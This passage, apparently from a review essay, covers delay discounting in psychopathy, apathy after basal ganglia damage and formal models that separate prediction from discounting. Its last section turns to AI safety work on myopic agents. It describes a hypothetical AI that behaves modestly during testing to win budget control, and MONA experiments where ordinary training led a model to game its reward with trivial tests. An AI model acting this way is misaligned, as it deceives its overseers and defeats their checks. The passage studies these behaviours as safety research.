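The attention account fits the countdown experiments less well. A prisoner listening to a voice count down to a shock has little else to attend to, yet his skin response is still weak. He may be deliberately thinking about something else, which would fit the coping explanation, but the countdown experiments can't confirm this. The regret experiment is also hard to explain by inattention, because choosing a wheel was the participants' main task. Perhaps they concentrated on what each wheel could win and did not compare the two. *Rational, emotional, or both?* suggests a broader problem, in which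 psychopathic people respond to emotional information when they attend to it but don't use it in later decisions. If so, directing their attention to a threat might restore their fear without always changing their choices. *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal*, a 2025 paper, still presents the two explanations as rivals.

### Waiting for a larger reward

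If people with psychopathy cared less about the future in general, they should also discount delayed rewards more steeply. Criminal offenders as a whole do. *Value preference in forensic population* (Sebalo, Darashkevich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies that compared offenders with other people, and seven found steeper discounting in the offenders. In a New Zealand study, $1,000 now was worth the same as $2,520 in a year to the average non-offender and $8,183 in a year to the average offender. The usual hyperbolic formula gives discount rates of about 0.004 and 0.020 per day for those answers.

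The evidence on psychopathy itself is much thinner. Sebalo and colleagues cover four relevant studies.

| Participants | Choice | Result for psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| 53 prisoners | Cigarettes, cola, pens or chocolate now, or more of them after up to a week | Unclear |
| 158 prisoners | A 40 percent chance of five cents at once, or an 80 percent chance after ten seconds | Psychopaths with low anxiety waited more often |
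| 45 offenders and 21 men without convictions | A gambling task in which waiting could bring a larger bet | No significant difference |
| 49 prisoners | A hypothetical sum, or up to 50 percent more a few weeks later | No direct association |

The first result is unclear because primary psychopaths chose the longest delay more often than other prisoners according to the review's table, but preferred shorter delays according to its text. The second study offered five cents and a ten-second wait, which has little to do with long-term planning, and Sebalo and colleagues rated its quality as poor. The prisoners without psychopathy may also have been impatient, which would make any extra impatience among the psychopaths harder to detect. Still, these studies give no good reason to think that offenders with psychopathy discount delayed rewards more steeply than other offenders.

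There is clearer evidence that people with psychopathic traits give less weight to other people. *Severity of Psychopathy in a Community-Recruited Sample* tested about 700 members of the public on social discounting, the tendency to give up less money for people who are less close to you. Participants made choices about people ranging from the person closest to them to an acquaintance ranked hundredth in closeness. Generosity fell much faster with social distance in people high in psychopathy, whose average area under the curve was 0.17, compared with 0.38 in everyone else. When the researchers considered the three traits together, only meanness predicted the difference. None of these choices involved a delay, so people who care very little about strangers may still care a good deal about their own futures.

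## Apathy after brain damage: outcomes understood but not acted on

People with psychopathy may ignore a likely punishment, but they still pursue what they want. Some people with damage to the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select and start actions, pursue almost nothing. They can walk, talk and reason, and will usually do a task if asked, but left alone they may sit in a chair all day. Neurologists call this condition auto-activation deficit because patients have lost the ability to start actions, and apparently thoughts, by themselves. It is also called athymhormia or loss of psychic self-activation.

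*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes two early cases from Dominique Laplane's group in Paris, one after a wasp sting and the other after carbon monoxide poisoning. In 1989, Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues reported on eight people with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides, who had lost their drive but kept their intellect. Habib also retells the case of a 19-year-old woman whose parents left her on a bench in their Corsican village one morning for a short rest. She was still there after sunset. On another day she got badly sunburnt at the beach because she didn't follow the shade of her umbrella as it moved.

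### A professor with nothing on his mind

One of Habib's own patients was a 60-year-old university professor. Small strokes had damaged the head of the caudate nucleus, part of the basal ganglia, on both sides of his brain. He used to start work as early as three in the morning, and he loved gardening, reading and fine food. Within a few weeks he lost interest in all of it. "I do things just because I ought to," he said. He had no appetite but still ate because he thought he should.

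In the consulting room the patient would sit silent and motionless until the neurologist asked him something, then give a short but sensible answer. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about in the meantime, he always said there had been "no thought at all". In more than seven years he never started the conversation. He still did some of his teaching, as a routine, and went to board meetings, where he never spoke first.

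The professor didn't seem sad, anxious or bored, which distinguishes his condition from depression, in which people tend to brood. His memory was intact and his intellect was still strong. The only test he clearly failed was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which EVR had found easy. After 50 trials, the professor hadn't found the first rule. Perhaps the test was hard for him because players aren't told the rule and have to keep coming up with new guesses.

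The professor's meals show that knowing what he ought to do could still motivate him a little. Another of Habib's patients, a retired police officer, didn't ask for food even after more than 24 hours without eating.

Habib also quotes a report on a 58-year-old travelling salesman who developed the same condition after two small strokes in the thalamus, which relays signals from the basal ganglia to the cortex. He showed no concern for his relatives, his business or the future. At first he also had trouble with memory and abstract reasoning. Those problems cleared up over the next year but the apathy remained, so poor reasoning is unlikely to have caused it.

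Damage to the basal ganglia doesn't usually have such severe effects. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia*, a review of published cases, found abulia (a general lack of initiative) in 28 percent of people with caudate damage, but in only 10 percent of those with damage to the lentiform nuclei. The lentiform nuclei include the globus pallidus, which was damaged in many of the Paris and Marseille patients. Habib suspects that the apathy lasts only when the damage affects both sides of the brain.

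### Squeezing a grip for money

Laplane thought that the basal ganglia normally activate the frontal cortex, and that his patients' frontal cortex was underactive because it lacked this input. Brain scans of seven of his eight patients showed low prefrontal metabolism. Habib proposes, more specifically, that part of the basal ganglia converts the emotional value of a thing into action. If he is right, a patient could still register that a reward is worth having but make no effort to get it.

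Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, tested this idea with a hand grip. They compared 13 people with auto-activation deficit after damage to both sides of the basal ganglia with 13 people with unmedicated Parkinson's disease. In one task, the experimenters told participants how hard to squeeze. In the other, participants could win different amounts of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The researchers measured skin conductance to see whether the money on offer produced an emotional reaction.

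The patients with auto-activation deficit followed the instructions as well as the Parkinson's patients did, so they could vary their grip. Their skin response to the money was also similar. But only the Parkinson's patients varied their force with the sum at stake. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the damage had disconnected movement from the emotional evaluation of rewards.

In the brain-imaging experiment *How the brain translates money into force*, healthy people squeezed harder for larger sums even when they couldn't report how much was at stake. This is nearly the opposite of the pattern in these patients, in whom money produced a bodily reaction but didn't influence effort.

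Patients with auto-activation deficit also differ from the Iowa group's ventromedial patients, some of whom could name the bad decks but showed no skin response before choosing them. If a missing bodily signal explains those bad choices, restoring the signal might lead to better ones. But in auto-activation deficit the signal seems to be present. Patients can apparently predict a reward and react to the prospect of it, yet still not act to get it. Someone who measured only their effort would wrongly conclude that the reward meant nothing to them.

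The evidence that these patients valued the money is not very strong, though. A skin response to a sum of money doesn't prove that a person wants it. The comparison group also had a brain disease that often causes apathy and can weaken bodily responses to reward, so a response that matches theirs may not be normal. With 13 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

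Besides the source of motivation, the two grip tasks differed in who decided how hard to squeeze. The instructions specified the force, but patients offered money had to choose it themselves. Perhaps they wanted the larger sums but failed to set themselves a target. That would still be a failure to turn a preference into action, but a clear target might be enough to overcome it.

### Too little reward or too much effort

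The grip task required everyone to squeeze and measured how hard they did it, whereas everyday apathy more often involves not starting at all. *Premovement activity in the mesocortical system links peak force*, a study of healthy people, makes a related distinction between motivation's "directing" effect, which determines the goal, and its "energizing" effect, which determines how vigorously someone pursues it.

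Masud Husain's group at Oxford has studied the decision to start an action. In *Distinct effects of apathy and dopamine on effort-based decision-making in Parkinson’s disease*, Le Heron, Plant and colleagues (2018) tested 39 people with Parkinson's, 21 of them apathetic, and 32 healthy people. On each of 180 trials, participants saw a cartoon tree with 1 to 15 apples, each worth a penny. A bar on the trunk showed how hard they would have to squeeze to earn the apples, from 10 to 80 percent of their maximum force. They could accept the offer, or refuse it and do nothing for as long as accepting would have taken.

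Saleh, Le Heron and colleagues (2021), in *Apathy in small vessel cerebrovascular disease*, list three reasons why an apathetic person might refuse. The reward may attract them too little, the effort may put them off too much, or they may be reluctant to do anything at all. A simple formula can represent all three:

tendency to accept = a × reward − b × effort² − c

Here a is how strongly the reward attracts a person, b is how strongly effort deters them, and c is their general reluctance. The effort is squared because people's aversion to squeezing rises faster than the force. People tend to accept an offer if the total is above zero.

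Suppose a is 1, b is 5 and c is 1, with reward measured in apples and effort as a fraction of the person's maximum. An offer of three apples for a 24 percent squeeze scores 3 − 0.3 − 1 = 1.7, and an offer of 15 apples for an 80 percent squeeze scores 15 − 3.2 − 1 = 10.8, so the person accepts both. The table shows what happens when one of the numbers changes.

| Change | Three apples, easy squeeze | Fifteen apples, hard squeeze |
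|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 (accept) | 10.8 (accept) |
| Reward attracts less (a = 1/3) | −0.3 (refuse) | 0.8 (accept) |
| Effort costs more (b = 25) | 0.6 (accept) | −2.0 (refuse) |
| More general reluctance (c = 3) | −0.3 (refuse) | 8.8 (accept) |

While on their usual medication, the apathetic Parkinson's patients accepted about 10 percentage points fewer offers than the other patients and 15 fewer than healthy people. They mostly turned down small rewards, especially when the effort was also low. When the reward was large enough, they were as willing to squeeze hard as the other patients. They didn't rate the squeezes as more demanding, and once they accepted an offer, they squeezed just as vigorously. Le Heron and colleagues concluded that the apathetic patients were less motivated by rewards, rather than more put off by effort.

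The results are strong evidence against the explanation that effort weighs more heavily in apathy. They distinguish less clearly between a weaker effect of reward and general reluctance, because either can make someone refuse only the small offer, as the table shows. The statistical analysis doesn't settle the question, because apathy had no significant effect across all offers once the researchers allowed for interactions, and its interaction with reward alone wasn't significant either. The effect of apathy depended on reward and effort together.

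The normal squeezing is consistent with the grip-force study. The bar on the tree showed patients how hard to squeeze, much as Schmidt and colleagues' instructions did, and people with auto-activation deficit also squeezed normally when given instructions.

Better evidence that apathy involves weaker sensitivity to reward comes from CADASIL, an inherited disease of the brain's small blood vessels. In *Dysfunctional effort-based decision-making underlies apathy in genetic cerebral small vessel disease*, Le Heron, Manohar and colleagues (2018) gave the apple task to 19 people with the disease, 11 of them apathetic, and 19 healthy people. They estimated sensitivity to reward and to effort separately, and found that the apathetic patients were less sensitive to reward but not more sensitive to effort. In another task, participants heard that they could win up to 0p, 10p or 50p for a quick eye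 movement. The apathetic patients' pupils widened less in response to the money, and people with weaker pupil responses also tended to be less sensitive to reward when choosing.

This seems to conflict with the grip-force study, where the bodily response to money appeared intact. Apathy may have different causes, so that some patients value the reward less while others value it but can't act on it. The two bodily measures may also reflect different things. Le Heron and colleagues note that pupil widening is linked to a brain system that prepares people for effort, so a patient who registered the 50p but didn't get ready to act might have a normal skin response and a weak pupil response. Measuring both in the same patients would help to settle this.

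Saleh and colleagues tested 82 people with the more common, non-inherited form of small-vessel disease. The more apathetic ones accepted fewer offers. They responded less to small rewards, as in the other two diseases, but they also avoided high effort. So two people with the same apathy score may be refusing for different reasons, and one might act if the reward were better while the other might need an easier task.

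### KD and the effect of dopamine

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a rare case of apathy that changed with drug treatment. The patient, KD, was a 41-year-old man who had had strokes in the globus pallidus on both sides. His IQ and strength were normal, and he wasn't depressed. He lost his job and didn't apply for unemployment benefit. He had been a keen music listener, but after moving flat he never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered". He knew that he had changed but showed little concern about it.

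In one test, KD had to look as quickly as possible at a target on the left or right, and he could earn money only for one side. Healthy people took 206 milliseconds on average to look at the rewarded side and 219 to look at the other. KD took 235 and 236, so the money made no difference. An hour after a single dose of levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, he took 211 and 238. The difference was no longer statistically significant when he was off the drug for four weeks, but it returned on ropinirole, which mimics dopamine. On ropinirole he also talked more freely, took more interest in events and found a job.

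KD is one patient, and his treatment included no placebo, so something other than levodopa may explain why he got a job. The eye movements are stronger evidence, because practice can't easily explain an effect that faded without the drug, and the same dose had no such effect in healthy people. Levodopa probably allowed what KD already knew about the value of work and unemployment benefit to influence what he did, since it is hard to see how the drug could have taught him anything about either.

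Other patients may not respond the same way. In Le Heron and colleagues' experiment on Parkinson's disease, dopamine medication raised the share of offers patients accepted by about 6 percentage points, but mainly for offers with high effort and high reward. It did not remove the apathetic patients' tendency to refuse small rewards. *Impaired reward sensitivity in Parkinson's depression is unresponsive to dopamine treatment* reports that depressed people with Parkinson's accepted fewer offers because rewards influenced their choices less, and that medication didn't correct this.

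### Foresight that needs a question

The professor may not have been thinking about outcomes at all, which would make him a weaker example than he seems of someone who understands outcomes and doesn't act on them. If his mind was as empty as he said, he was not predicting that his career would suffer and then ignoring the prediction. He could probably have made the prediction if the neurologist had asked him to. Similarly, the woman on the beach must have known that the sun burns, but she may never have thought of sunburn as the shade moved away.

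Shugar, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) suggest that damage to the basal ganglia can make it harder to start thoughts, much as Parkinson's disease can make people freeze when they try to walk. On this view, auto-activation deficit reduces both modelling and caring in daily life, because each depends on thoughts that the patient no longer starts. Habib notes that prompting sometimes fails to produce the right behaviour, and the salesman stopped whatever he was doing when the prompts stopped.

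Patients with milder problems may show more clearly that modelling the future and caring about it are separate. According to *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, people who have trouble starting activities after a brain injury often talk about plans and goals and know what they want to do. They can at least think about the future, but talking about a plan with a therapist doesn't show that someone thinks about it at home, and a person can describe a goal without wanting it very much.

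The experiments are also limited because the rewards were more or less immediate. Le Heron and colleagues made refusing an offer take as long as accepting it, so that impatience wouldn't affect the choices. An agent that cared only about immediate rewards could therefore do perfectly well at the apple task. In Fellows and Farah's study of frontal damage, apathy was associated with a shorter time horizon but not with the discount rate.

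A more direct test would be to offer people with auto-activation deficit a choice between money today and more money next month, and then leave them to collect it themselves. A patient might sensibly choose to wait for the larger sum when asked, but then never collect it.

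## Formal models that separate prediction from discounting, and models that join them

Brain injuries rarely remove exactly one ability, so studying patients alone can't settle whether a mind could predict the distant future and be indifferent to it. Mathematical models help because every part is explicit. In some models, the weight on later outcomes is a number that can change without affecting any forecast, while in others the same number also limits how far ahead the model forecasts. In one model, an agent cares fully about the future and looks impatient only because it forecasts badly.

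### A planner that can ignore what it predicts

The simplest case comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to collect as much reward as possible. Momennejad (2024), in *Memory and Planning in Brains and Machines*, describes a planner that stores two things: the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and the reward for the action. To choose, it chains these single steps together, works out where each course of action leads, and adds up the rewards:

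value = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward t steps from now, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A smaller γ puts less weight on later rewards, as does a larger discount rate k.

Suppose the planner can have 1 point now or 10 points in five steps. If γ is 0.5, the later reward is worth 10 × 0.5⁵ = 0.31, so the planner takes the single point. If γ is 0.9, the later reward is worth 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.9, so it waits. The planner switches at a γ of about 0.63. At a γ of 0, the planner is a myopic agent that gives later rewards no weight, and no finite k can reduce their weight to zero.

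This design completely separates modelling the future from caring about it. The patient planner and the impatient one have the same model of the world. The discount factor affects only how they add up the rewards, not what they predict will happen after five steps. A programmer could query the impatient planner's model and get the correct prediction that waiting would bring 10 points, yet the planner would still take the 1 point.

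Prediction and discounting may be less separate in practice. At a γ of 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its value, so a planner designed to save effort would stop searching before then. It could still predict the tenth step if queried, but it wouldn't consider that step when choosing. Similarly, EVR may have known what a bad investment would do to him without thinking of it. The problem is bigger for a planner that learns only from its own experience, because if it always takes the immediate point, it never observes what would have happened five steps later had it passed that point up. The two people with frontal injuries in infancy may have learned little about other people for a similar reason.

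A single fixed γ also fits human choices poorly. Offered 5 points now or 10 in five steps, a planner with a γ of 0.5 takes the 5 and one with a γ of 0.9 waits. Neither choice changes if both rewards move ten steps further away, because the extra delay shrinks both values by the same proportion. But people often switch to the larger reward when both are far off.

Averaging several discount factors can explain the switch, according to *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain*. If an agent averages the weights of these two planners, 10 points in five steps are worth 3.1, so 5 points now are better. If both rewards are ten steps further away, the 5 points are worth 0.87 and the 10 points 1.03, so waiting is better. With a suitable range of discount factors, the average follows the hyperbola that researchers fit to human choices.

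The same paper describes Sozou's proposal that animals discount later rewards because those rewards may disappear. If the risk is 10 percent at each step, 10 points have a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of surviving five steps, so they are worth 5.9 on average, even to an agent that doesn't mind waiting. This agent would make the same choices as the planner with a γ of 0.9, but asking both how likely the points were to arrive would distinguish them, because this agent would forecast 59 percent and the planner 100 percent.

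### Predictions with the discount built in

Chaining single steps together takes a lot of computation. An agent can reduce this by storing some results in advance, but the review *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that stored results are accurate only for certain questions.

The extreme case is a model-free agent, which stores one value for each action and nothing about what the action leads to. If its discount factor γ is close to 1, it can learn to give up small rewards for larger ones later without forecasting what those rewards will be. This looks like concern without foresight, but it explains K.C.'s choices poorly. A simple model-free agent learns an action's value by trying it, and K.C. could weigh offers of money ten years away that he had never tried.

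The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, stores more than this but less than a full model. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, describe it as a table, M, with a row for each situation the agent could be in now and a column for each one it could reach later. Each entry is the number of visits the agent can expect to make to the later situation, with a visit t steps away counting as γᵗ of a visit. If P holds the probabilities of moving between situations in one step, given how the agent usually behaves, then:

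M = I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

value = M × R

I is the identity matrix, which counts the situation the agent is in now, and R lists the reward in each situation.

On the path to the 10 points, the entry that links the start to the reward is 0.031 if γ is 0.5 and 0.59 if γ is 0.9. Multiplying by 10 gives the same values as before, so this agent makes the same choices as the planner. But an entry of 0.031 could mean either that the agent will certainly arrive in five steps, or that it has a 1 in 16 chance of arriving on the next step and will otherwise never get there. If the stored numbers also contain random errors of about 0.05, an entry of 0.031 is hard to tell from zero, while 0.59 is still clearly above zero.

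Lowering γ therefore makes the agent less patient and also shortens the period it can usefully predict. That period is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 2 steps at a γ of 0.5 and 10 at 0.9. With exact numbers and any γ above zero, someone could still calculate P from M and recover every prediction, but neurons are noisy, so a brain probably couldn't.

The rewards are still separate from the predictions. Stachenfeld and colleagues point out that a rat that has eaten its fill can recalculate the value of every place at once, without relearning where each path leads. Such an agent can stop caring about one kind of outcome and still predict it as well as before. But if it stops caring about all distant outcomes, by lowering γ, it also stops predicting them.

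An agent with several tables could avoid this loss. *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus* describes how a set of tables with different discount factors can recover the order of future events. For a certain arrival in five steps, the entries are 0.031 at a γ of 0.5 and 0.59 at 0.9. For a 1 in 16 chance of arrival on the next step, they are 0.031 and 0.056, so comparing the tables distinguishes the two forecasts. An agent that used its long-range table to answer questions and its short-range table to choose would predict a distant future that had almost no effect on its choices.

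### Does the brain store predictions like this?

People's mistakes suggest that they use something like a successor representation. In experiments that Momennejad reviews, participants learned which sequences of steps led to which rewards. The experimenters then changed either the rewards or the links between the steps. A one-step planner should adapt equally well to both changes. A successor table still works when the rewards change, but when the links change it is out of date until the agent tries the new routes or mentally replays them. People adapted to both changes, but they made more mistakes and took longer when the links had changed. They probably combine stored predictions with some replay. In a later brain-scanning study, people whose brain activity still reflected the old links made more of these mistakes.

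The best-known evidence from the brain concerns place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when an animal is in a particular place. Stachenfeld and colleagues propose that a place cell's firing reflects how soon and how often the animal is likely to visit that place. This explains why, when a rat keeps running along a track in one direction, the area in which a cell fires stretches back towards where the rat came from, so that the cell starts firing before the rat arrives. The theory also predicts that these areas should be larger near a reward, but one experiment found that they were about the same size there as elsewhere.

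The areas get larger from one end of the hippocampus to the other, which Stachenfeld and colleagues think may reflect a range of discount factors. Momennejad describes a test of this idea in people, who travelled through a virtual Toronto in a brain scanner. She and Iva Brunec compared the brain activity at each point of a route with that at the points that followed. The predictions seemed to reach about 25 metres ahead in the back of the hippocampus, 100 to 300 metres in the orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the hippocampus, and up to a kilometre in the front of the prefrontal cortex. The longest range appeared only when people found their own way to a goal, not when they followed an arrow.

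Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues (2026), in *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, found different predictive horizons in two brain areas of rats and mice. They compared recordings from neurons with successor representations simulated at many values of γ. A γ of 0.9 fitted best in CA1, a part of the hippocampus, and 0.995 fitted best in the subiculum, which receives signals from CA1. The simulation took 10 to 12 steps a second, so these values correspond to horizons of about one second and 20 seconds. The evidence is much weaker for CA1, where the successor representation fitted no better than a model of simple place fields without prediction.

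*Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity* (Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that also counts against predictive place cells in CA1. Five rats moved between four identical boxes by pushing through doors, some of which the experimenters later locked. The rats soon learned to push less on the locked doors. Locking a door changes where a rat can go next, so the cells near it should have changed their firing if they were predicting the rat's future positions, but they didn't. The rats' knowledge of the locked doors must have been somewhere else in the brain, or in a form that these recordings couldn't detect.

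Results from people are mixed too. Ekman, Kusch and colleagues (2023), in *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events*, report successor-like activity in the hippocampus and visual cortex after people repeatedly saw four items in the same order. *The brain hierarchically represents the past and future during multistep anticipation* reports that the hippocampus represented places coming up soon but suppressed more distant ones, and that people with more suppression were slower to answer questions about the distant places.

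The brain probably stores some predictions at several horizons, though possibly not in CA1. None of these experiments involved looking further ahead than a trip across a city, so they provide little evidence about how anyone values $100 received a year from now.

### A patient agent with poor forecasts

In both the planner and the successor representation, a low γ means the agent cares less about later rewards. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) shows that an agent can seem impatient even when it gives later rewards their full weight.

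Suppose a woman is deciding what she would give up for a holiday that is t months away. She knows from experience what such holidays are worth to her on average (μ) and how much they vary (a variance of σᵤ²). She also imagines this particular holiday, which gives her an estimate, s. The estimate is right on average but noisy, and Gabaix and Laibson assume that the noise grows with the delay, so that its variance is tσₑ². Her best guess combines what she knows about holidays in general with what she imagines about this one:

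best guess = μ + w(s − μ), where w = σᵤ²/(σᵤ² + tσₑ²)

The noisier the estimate, the smaller its weight w, and the closer her guess stays to the average. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by σᵤ² gives:

w = 1/(1 + ct), where c = σₑ²/σᵤ²

If μ is zero, her average guess about a reward that is really worth A is A/(1 + ct), which is the standard hyperbola for delay discounting with c in place of k.

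For example, if the prior variance is 100 and the noise variance is 10 for each month of delay, c is 0.1. On average, she will value a 10-point reward at 10/1.5 = 6.7 points if it is five months away and at 10/2 = 5 points if it is ten months away. If she is offered 6 points now instead, she will typically wait five months for the larger reward but not ten. Anyone who saw only her choices would conclude that she discounts the future at a rate of 0.1 per month, but she cares about a point in ten months as much as a point today.

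Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Hitting it will do her 4 units of harm, and steering around it will do 2. Hitting most potholes does about 1. From far away she sees the pothole so poorly that she gives what she sees only a tenth of the weight and relies on her knowledge of typical potholes for the rest. On average, she therefore expects hitting it to do 1 + 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 1.3 units of harm, which is less than 2, so she drives on and hits it. Her poor view explains this choice without assuming that she cares less about damage because it is a few seconds away.

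If this is how people work, some apparent lack of concern for the future is really a lack of foresight, and people should become more patient when they understand their options better. Gabaix and Laibson cite a supporting experiment in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10 percent per second in an abstract computer task, but discounted very little when a task with the same timing resembled foraging. The model also predicts that people won't pay to restrict their own future choices, because they have no self-control problem to guard against. Most experiments have found only weak demand for such restrictions.

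When the average isn't zero, the model can, oddly, give an event a higher value the further away it is. If someone expects parties to be worth 1 point on average, and a dull party is worth only half a point, she will value it more highly the further away it is, because her estimate moves towards the average. With a c of 0.1, even a bad event worth −1 has an average estimated value above zero for her if it is more than ten months away.

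A hyperbolic curve alone is weak evidence for the model. Gabaix and Laibson show that if the noise variance grows exponentially, the agent discounts exponentially, and if the noise is the same at every delay, value drops once and then stays flat. Since different patterns of noise can produce different curves, researchers need to measure people's forecasts separately from their choices. The review *Intertemporal prosocial behavior* describes a similar model in which people are unsure of the length of the delay rather than the reward's value. Gabaix and Laibson accept that people may also have real time preferences.

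Gershman and Bhui (2020), in *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice*, add that people can reduce the noise by thinking harder, and do so when more is at stake. This would explain why most people discount large rewards less steeply than small ones. Gershman and Bhui found support for this in two existing data sets and a new experiment, where the size of the effect was related to how erratic people's choices were.

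### What each model predicts for patients and cues

The three models make different predictions about the human cases, although each prediction depends on an assumption about what the injury or cue changes.

| Model | Amnesia | Ventromedial damage | Cues to imagine the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with a separate γ | Normal patience if the person still knows the relevant facts | If γ falls, steep discounting of all rewards but normal forecasts | No change unless the cue alters γ |
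| Successor representation | Abnormal choices over the short horizons that the hippocampus covers | Steep discounting and a short time horizon in the same people | More patience and a longer time horizon |
| Noisy forecasts | Steep discounting if forecasts of value get worse | Steep discounting and poor forecasts | More patience if the cue makes a good reward easier to forecast |

The planner most easily explains why people with amnesia discount future money normally, because it needs only the amounts and the dates. But it doesn't explain why the amnesic patients who waited for photographs were almost as willing to wait when the delay was longer.

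The successor representation explains the results with the photographs surprisingly well. If the hippocampus holds short-range tables and the prefrontal cortex long-range ones, losing the hippocampus would remove the steepest discounting from the average. In the earlier example, the weight of a reward five steps away rises from 0.31 to 0.59 when the table with a γ of 0.5 is dropped. Patients with hippocampal damage would then wait unusually long when the delays are a few seconds but choose normally when they are months, which is roughly what they did. But this explanation was made after the results were known, and most experiments on rats found that hippocampal damage made them less willing to wait.

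If people estimate a reward's value by imagining a scene, the noisy-forecast model implies that K.C.'s estimates were almost pure noise and that he should have discounted very steeply, which he did not. Supporters of the model could reply that he estimated the value of $100 from facts instead. That is plausible, but the model then makes no definite prediction about amnesia until someone measures how accurately these patients forecast what a reward will be worth to them.

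Ciaramelli and colleagues' patients with ventromedial damage were unusually impatient only when the reward was large. A simple fall in the discount factor γ doesn't seem to explain this, because it should make people discount both small and large rewards more steeply. Gershman and Bhui's version of the noisy-forecast model can explain it. If healthy people think harder about $2,000 than about $100, and the damage stops the extra thought from improving the forecast, patients will discount the large reward at much the same rate as the small one.

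Research on the brain regions involved gives some support to the successor representation. *Learning of distant state predictions by the orbitofrontal cortex in humans* reports that the orbitofrontal and ventromedial cortex represented distant future states, with no sign of this in the hippocampus. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* also argues that the prefrontal cortex could store successor predictions. In *The medial prefrontal cortex is required for prospective navigation*, animals with an impaired medial prefrontal cortex could remember where they had just been but couldn't use this to work out where to go next. However, Fellows and Farah's patients with ventromedial damage had a short time horizon but discounted normally, and the two should have changed together if one table of predictions served both tasks.

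None of the three models explains why some patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage named the bad decks in the Iowa Gambling Task and still chose from them, because in all three an agent acts on the values it calculates. For the same reason, the models can't explain auto-activation deficit, if patients with that condition really do value the money they make no effort to win.

The planner has difficulty accounting for the effect of cues to imagine the future, because the sums and dates on the screen stay the same. Kinley's thesis, *Time in mind*, includes a planner that could respond to these cues. Each step of waiting carries a small risk of ending up with nothing, and the cue lowers the planner's estimate of that risk. Lowering the estimate far enough can produce any level of patience. On this account, the cue changes a forecast without changing concern for the future.

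Gabaix and Laibson also interpret the cues as improving forecasts, and they cite Peters and Büchel's experiment in support. If so, a cue should help only if it tells people something about the reward, but pleasant events unrelated to the reward also make people more patient. Better forecasts should also make people less patient when a reward turns out to be worth less than they had assumed. Noisy forecasts may well cause some ordinary impatience, but improving them probably isn't the main reason the cues work.

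If the successor representation is right and a cue makes people switch to a longer-range table, the cue should also make them look further ahead in other tasks. Researchers could test this by giving people Fellows and Farah's time-horizon task with and without the cue beforehand.

A more general test would pay people immediately for accurate forecasts of distant outcomes. An impatient planner would do well, because its model is sound and the payment is immediate. An agent with only a short-range successor table would do badly, however much it wanted the money, and so would a patient agent with noisy forecasts. If the patient agent were then given accurate forecasts, it would start choosing the larger, later rewards, while the impatient planner's choices would not change.

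## Attempts to build AI that predicts the long term without pursuing it

Some AI safety researchers want powerful systems to be myopic, like the planner with a discount factor of zero, which predicts later rewards but gives them no weight. Such a system has no reason to give up reward now for influence later. Suppose a hospital trains an AI to order supplies, and the AI accidentally comes to value placing large orders. If it also cares about next year, it may order modestly during testing so that the developers give it control of the budget. A myopic AI with the same flaw would over-order on the first day, and the developers would notice.

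*Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay, describes a test for this. An agent that presses a button gains 1 point in the current episode (one complete run through a task) but loses 10 points in the next. A myopic agent that values points presses the button. An agent that doesn't press it is giving up reward now for reward later, as the far-sighted ordering system would.

The essay also distinguishes myopic training from a myopic agent. Myopic training rewards each action only for its immediate or near-term results. Developers can arrange that fairly easily, but they can't directly choose what the trained system will care about. It may still care about the long term, just as shop staff paid commission every Friday may still save for retirement.

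### Immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a form of myopic training in detail. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits an early action with the rewards that come later. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits an action only with what it earns at once, but part of that is a forecast by an overseer, who may be a person or another AI:

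training reward = immediate reward + overseer's estimate of the action's later usefulness

A planner with a discount factor of zero counts only immediate reward, so it takes 1 point now over 10 points in five steps. If an overseer adds 6 points of approval for waiting, the planner waits, because waiting scores 6 and taking the point scores 1. It still gives no weight to the 10 points. As long as the overseer keeps approving each step, this planner would make the same choices as a patient one.

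Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's estimates are perfect, the short-sighted agent does as well over the whole task as any agent could. If the estimates instead describe what a human expert would achieve from that point on, the agent does at least as well as the expert. They also show that the agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not later ones.

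They tested MONA in three environments. In each, MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first environment, a language model wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem well. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. For example, if the problem is to recognise isosceles triangles and every test uses an isosceles triangle, a program that always answers "yes" will pass. The MONA model received less reward in training, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests. This pattern held across ten training runs of each method. However, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it would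 have room to improve, and they think this may have affected how it learned.

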